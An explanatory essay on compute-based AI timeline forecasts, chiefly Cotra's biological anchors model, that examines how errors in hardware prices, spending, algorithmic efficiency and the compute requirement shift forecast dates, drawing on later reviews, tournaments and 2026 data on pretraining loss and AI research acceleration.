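A compute-based timeline forecasts when AI will reach some ability by estimating when enough computing power will be available. An error in the forecast price of hardware shifts that date by an amount that depends on how fast the other inputs grow.

### How a compute-based timeline works

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train an AI model:

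training compute = dollars spent × operations per dollar

Researchers also keep finding ways to reach the same result with fewer operations. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, the number of operations that the same result would have taken with the algorithms of some fixed year:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

A separate estimate, the requirement, says how much effective compute is enough. If effective compute is C today, the requirement is R, and effective compute multiplies by g every year, then

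years to go = ln(R/C) / ln(g)

OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train in 2020. If the AI being forecast requires 10^35 operations, and training compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency grows 3.6-fold a year, the wait from 2020 is 21.6 years. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, the wait is 11.7 years. This growth rate combines operations per dollar, spending and algorithmic efficiency, and hardware forecasters can help only with operations per dollar. Spending depends on investors, and algorithmic efficiency depends on researchers. Nobody knows how to measure in advance how many operations the AI will require.

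### What Cotra assumed

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report forecast "transformative" AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would require using comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists them as the computation done over all of evolution, the computation done in one human lifetime, the computing power of the brain, and the amount of information in the genome. All of them rely on an estimate of how many operations per second a brain performs.

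Astral Codex Ten's 2022 review of *Biological Anchors* explains how Cotra turned an estimate of the brain's computation into an estimate of the computation needed to train a human-level AI. She supposed that such an AI would do 10^16 operations per second when running. At about 10 operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the network), it would have 10^15 parameters, 10,000 times as many as GPT-3. She then used past machine-learning projects to estimate how much training a network that size needs. The amount also depends on how far ahead the AI has to plan, so she calculated it for seconds, weeks and years. Her weighted average was around 10^35 operations, about twelve orders of magnitude more than GPT-3's training took.

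| Input | Cotra's assumption in 2020 | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 1.32-fold a year (doubling every 2.5 years) | About 1.3-fold a year |
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubling every two years | Fairly close up to 2025 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 1.3-fold a year | About 3.0-fold a year |
| Requirement | About 10^35 operations with 2020 algorithms | Unknown |

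Cotra thought her hardware forecast was the easiest one to improve. Hadshar quotes her calling it the estimate "most likely to be knowably mistaken", because she had not read the industry's technical reports or interviewed a hardware expert. She considered most of her other estimates more uncertain. Prices had improved more slowly between 2008 and 2018 than before, and she chose a rate between that decade's and the older trend. Her rate almost exactly matches the 30 percent a year by which AI chips have improved since. She also expected specialised chips to bring a one-time gain of about sixfold within five to ten years. If she meant this gain to be in addition to the trend, her forecast was somewhat high.

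Her assumptions also imply a testable forecast of training compute. In 2020 she estimated that 1.3 × 10^23 operations cost about $1 million. If prices halved twice by 2025, $1 billion would buy 5 × 10^26. According to Epoch AI's estimates, the first model to use more than 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. The error factor is therefore at least 0.2, and closer to 1 if Grok-3 used well over 10^26. That is good for a forecast of growth by a factor of several thousand.

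### Where the twenty years went

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten reviewed the forecast in February 2026 using a report card by John Crox. Crox had graded Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model. Davidson had added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Training compute grew 3.6-fold, and algorithmic efficiency grew 3.0-fold instead of the expected 1.3-fold.

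The figures are consistent, since 3.6 × 3.0 is 10.8, and they support Alexander's verdict. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 77 percent of the gap in yearly growth (ln(3.0/1.3) / ln(10.7/3.6)). Training compute accounts for the rest, and its expected growth must have been about 2.8-fold a year. That can't be Cotra's own forecast for 2020 to 2025, because going from 10^23 to 5 × 10^26 in five years requires 5.5-fold growth a year. She expected compute to grow quickly until 2025 and slowly afterwards.

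A simplified version of her model shows how much each input matters. It asks when effective compute reaches 10^35.

| Training compute | Algorithmic efficiency, growth per year | Requirement reached |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's path | 1.3-fold | 2045 |
| Cotra's path | 1.68-fold | 2039 |
| Cotra's path | 3.0-fold | 2033 |
| 3.6-fold a year from 2020 | 1.3-fold | 2038 |
| 3.6-fold a year from 2020 | 3.0-fold | 2032 |

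Cotra's full model gives a later date than 2045 because it spreads probability over many possible requirements and limits how far algorithms can improve. Even so, correcting only its assumptions about algorithms makes the date twelve years earlier, within a year of the date from the fully corrected model. Crox got a similar date, 2030, when he put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model.

The scenario in the fourth row could not happen, because by 2038 a single training run would cost about $49 trillion, a large part of what the world produces in a year. Cotra was right that growth in spending has to slow, but when is uncertain. In the last row, the final run costs about $90 billion, which is enormous but conceivable.

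Cotra would have used the 1.68-fold rate if she had taken her main source at face value. That source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition programs from 2012 to 2019 and found that the computation needed to match the 2012 program, AlexNet, halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built. In the simplified model, that adjustment delays the forecast by six years. The other six years of delay come from the choice of task. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

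Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. The blogger Nostalgebraist mentioned this at the time, while mainly complaining that the model was mostly an assumption that Moore's law would continue. Marius Hobbhahn, who later forecast the end of GPU progress, objected that Cotra had used single values instead of ranges for the price trend and for algorithms. His objection has held up best, since her model gave less than a 10 percent chance of dates as early as today's typical forecast.

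In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten noticed that her post announcing the move listed about five changes, none of them simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. She attributed most of them to further thought and discussion rather than to events. The commenter suspected that social pressure had kept her original date late enough to seem respectable. Alexander answered that Cotra had used practically the only study available and that her other inputs were roughly right. The five changes show that she had more room for judgement than Alexander acknowledged, but they don't show whether she favoured earlier or later dates, or why.

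### How well anyone knows the rate for algorithms

The corrected dates depend on Epoch AI's 3.0-fold figure, which is much less certain than a chip's price. Epoch AI attributes the yearly saving to a combination of better training techniques and better data. OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* summarises a small-scale study of open models from 2019 to 2025 that attributes most of the gain to data. Someone has to find or pay for better data, so that part of the trend may not continue at the same rate.

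Researchers usually infer the rate of algorithmic progress by comparing models that differ in both size and algorithms. *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* shows that the estimate comes out too high if the developers with the best algorithms also use less computing, and too low if they use more. In a simple simulation, the bias reached a factor of four in either direction. The paper also gives weak, openly speculative evidence that Epoch AI's estimate may be nine times too high.

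Comparing the cost of reaching the same result at different times avoids that problem. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Karpathy reports matching GPT-2's performance for about $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. If hardware prices improved by 30 percent a year, software and data contributed the remaining 1.9-fold a year. That is faster than Cotra assumed and slower than 3.0-fold a year, but GPT-2 is now a small model, and progress on easy tasks tends to understate progress at the frontier.

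### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Between June and October 2022, 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier tournaments) and 89 experts made forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Three of the quantities they forecast matched Cotra's inputs: the lowest price of a billion FLOP/s, the cost of the largest AI experiment, and the gain in training efficiency over AlexNet.

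Hadshar put the superforecasters' median forecasts of prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model and kept her estimate of how much computing AI would require. The model then gave a 35 percent chance that enough computing would be available by 2070 and a 60 percent chance by 2100, compared with about 46 percent by 2050 with Cotra's own inputs. The superforecasters' forecasts therefore delayed the median date by decades. Their stated opinions about AI were even more cautious.

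The tournament's forecasts did worse than Cotra's, even though they were made two years later. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates of computing per dollar and of the cost of the most expensive training run had already shown the forecasts for the end of 2024 to be inaccurate. The forecast for the most expensive run must have been too low, because that record can only rise. The forecasters also stopped updating a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off much of the spending. The question about algorithms used the same image-recognition task that had misled Cotra.

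### OpenAI's 2018 trend and AI 2027

In May 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. Its trend line ended at AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from late 2017 that took about 1.6 × 10^23 operations. Extended from there, the line reaches 10^26 operations in mid-2020. GPT-3, one of the largest models of that year, used about 10^23, so the error factor is roughly 0.001. Grok-3 passed 10^26 in February 2025, which makes the date error nearly five years.

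OpenAI had argued only that the trend might well continue in the short term, and had warned that cost would eventually limit it. If computation per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year, spending must rise almost ninefold a year for computation to grow 11.5-fold. The largest runs of 2018 used hardware worth a few million dollars, so continuing the trend would have required hardware worth a billion dollars by about 2020.

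Later extrapolations of model size were off by less. Each of OpenAI's numbered models had used roughly a hundred times as much computing as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations in 2025 to continue that trend, but it used fewer.

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group of forecasters, came with a separate forecast of computing supply. It predicted that the world's total AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year, or about tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, and that the leading company would hold 15 to 20 percent of it at the end. Both figures look good so far. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in newly sold AI computing power at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grows equally fast, actual supply will outgrow the forecast by about 11 percent a year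 and be 1.3 times the forecast by December 2027. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's supply at the end of 2025.

The scenario was less accurate about how companies would use their chips. Its leading developer trains a model with 10^27 operations in late 2025 and prepares for 10^28. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. The disclosure covers most models rather than the largest, so it can't show exactly how far off the scenario was. It also makes Epoch AI's projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 look high, though some developers don't publish enough for their models to be counted.

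Smaller training runs haven't delayed the other events in the AI 2027 scenario. In November 2026 the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts that several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. As with Cotra's forecast, hardware supply was close to what was predicted and software progress was faster.

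### How many years a hardware error costs

If effective compute turns out to be E times the forecast, and it multiplies by g each year, the date moves by

delay in years = −ln(E) / ln(g)

With growth of 1.4-fold a year, a threefold shortfall costs 3.3 years. At 4.5-fold it costs 0.7. The table uses current rates.

| What keeps growing | g | Delay from a threefold shortfall | Delay from a tenfold shortfall |
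|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware price only | 1.3 | 4.2 years | 8.8 years |
| New AI chips sold | 2.5 | 1.2 years | 2.5 years |
| Training compute, as in 2020–2025 | 3.6 | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |
| Hardware price and algorithms, constant spending | 3.9 | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| Hardware price, algorithms and spending | 10.7 | 0.5 years | 1.0 year |

According to Farmer and Lafond's formula with independent shocks, a ten-year forecast of transistor costs is unlikely to be wrong by much more than a factor of ten. At recent growth rates of effective compute, an error that large would shift an AI timeline by only a year. Kurzweil's forecast for 2019 was 1,400 times too high at 32-bit precision. An AI timeline based on it would be 28 years too early if only hardware prices improved, but three years too early if effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year.

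A one-time error in the level of computing causes only these small delays. A lasting change in growth matters more because it affects the whole remaining wait. Suppose the requirement is a thousand times the current level. At 10.7-fold growth a year, reaching it takes 2.9 years. If spending stops growing, hardware and algorithms still provide 3.9-fold growth a year, and the wait is 5.1 years. If algorithmic progress also slows to Cotra's 1.3-fold a year, the wait is 13 years.

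Spending could slow for several reasons. A single company's computing has lately grown faster than the world's because its share has been rising. If OpenAI's total grows 3.6-fold a year and the world's grows 2.5-fold, OpenAI's share will rise from about an eighth to a half in under four years, and after that it can't outgrow the market for long. Money is also a limit. Epoch AI puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year, and cites an estimate that all generative AI earns nearly $200 billion, around a thousandth of the world economy. To sustain 2.5-fold annual growth in chips while prices improve 1.3-fold, spending would have to nearly double every year. If spending started at a thousandth of the world economy, seven doublings would take it past a tenth.

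The table probably understates the delay a hardware shortfall would cause, because its figures leave out the effect of hardware on algorithmic progress. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need chips. A shortage would therefore slow algorithmic progress too, and the real delay would lie somewhere between the last row and the rows above it.

### Whether biology can supply the requirement

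Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of AI, attacked the method itself in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021). His central objection was that computation in animals has no known relation to the computation an AI needs. Evolution found human intelligence through animals eating each other, while researchers find algorithms by thinking and experimenting, so the amount of computation evolution used is no useful guide to the amount researchers will need. If he is right, even a perfect hardware forecast doesn't help, because it only predicts when the industry will reach an arbitrary amount of computation.

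He also expected new methods to change the requirement abruptly. In 2022, Astral Codex Ten replied on behalf of Cotra's employer that the model already had a term for algorithmic progress, that readers could set it as high as they liked, and that the result wasn't very sensitive to it. The last claim was wrong, since the realistic value moves the date by twelve years in the simplified model.

Cotra's defenders made a better case in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay. Carl Shulman argued that computing had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers had grown by only a few, so a forecaster who can model just one input carefully should choose computing. Vanessa Kosoy replied that a constant number of researchers still produces better algorithms every year, and asked whether any realistic amount of computing would let a simple chatbot from the 1960s compete with GPT-3.

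Mark Xu answered that each algorithm has a range in which more computing helps. Within an old algorithm's range, a new one isn't much better, and its main advantage is that it keeps improving after the old one stops. On that view, new algorithms arrive in time to let the trend in computing continue, and effective compute is a sensible unit. Kosoy doubted that one smooth relation would hold across very different algorithms. Xu conceded that estimating the original requirement was the hard part, and that an estimate in operations could be as wrong as one in watts.

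Paul Christiano used data from chess to compare progress in hardware and software. Modern software could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing. Running the old software on modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than a thousand. But software looks much more important for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because no affordable amount of hardware would bring the old programs to that level. The chess data therefore support Shulman or Kosoy, depending on which year's performance is the goal.

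By 2026 Alexander thought that the anchors had held up. The extreme ones roughly cancel, and using only the most plausible one, based on a brain that plans hours to days ahead, barely changes the result. This is weaker support than it sounds, because two bad estimates can cancel even if the middle one is wrong. Alexander allows that it may have been luck.

Progress since 2020 gives some reason to think that the 10^35 requirement was too high. At 10.7-fold growth a year, effective compute in 2026 would be about 10^29, a million times below the requirement, yet OpenAI already describes its models' abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity as transformative. This isn't conclusive, because OpenAI uses the word more loosely than Cotra, whose definition concerned the whole economy. But if the requirement were a thousand times lower, Cotra's original growth rates would have put transformative AI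 in the late 2030s instead of the mid-2040s. Errors in the requirement shift the forecast date by the same formula as errors in hardware, but plausible errors in the requirement are much larger.

### Computing and ability in 2026

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives figures that compare computing with results more directly. It lists the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, of OpenAI's models on text held back from training. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how poorly the model predicts the next piece of text, on average. GPT-3.5 scored 0.99, GPT-4 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct continuation a typical probability of 37 percent, and a loss of 0.76 means 47 percent.

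Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, 2026). The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Under the usual scaling laws, each further reduction takes a larger multiple of computing than the last, so steady growth in chips should produce a gradual slowdown. Sales of new AI computing power have not accelerated similarly. They have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023.

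The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had been progressing more slowly than its resources allowed. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model of March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. OpenAI similarly credits long-term research and investment in computing for most of the acceleration, and automation for a smaller part. If that is right, the fair rate is the average across the stall and the recovery. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year, roughly twice the old rate and a quarter of the new one.

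Measurement may also contribute. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports a concern that, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces, which could affect the scores. It also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact. Zvi doubts it. The later models that account for the steep part of the line came after that change.

Even without the acceleration, the figures fit poorly with forecasts based on computing alone. Zvi notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, yet GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. The figures he published, as reported by IT之家, show how much that stage can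 add. The last column is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining and ranked below o1 and o3. This is partly the kind of change Yudkowsky expected, in which a new method changes how much ability a given amount of pretraining produces. Alexander acknowledges a break in the trend around 2024 but considers it too small to count as a new paradigm. It was still large enough to matter for anyone who used the size of pretraining runs to predict when a particular ability would arrive.

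AI may also be speeding up the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Zvi summarises, estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes most of the increase to AI doing research. Outsiders can't check this well, because METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If algorithmic efficiency grew 9-fold a year instead of 3-fold, effective compute would grow 32-fold a year, and a threefold hardware shortfall would delay it by less than four months.

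OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. From 0.76, reaching that range would take five or six months at the rate of decline since February 2026, a year and a half to two years at the average rate since GPT-4, and around three years at the old rate. If effective compute keeps growing at its recent rate, a threefold error in the price of chips would move the date by about half a year.
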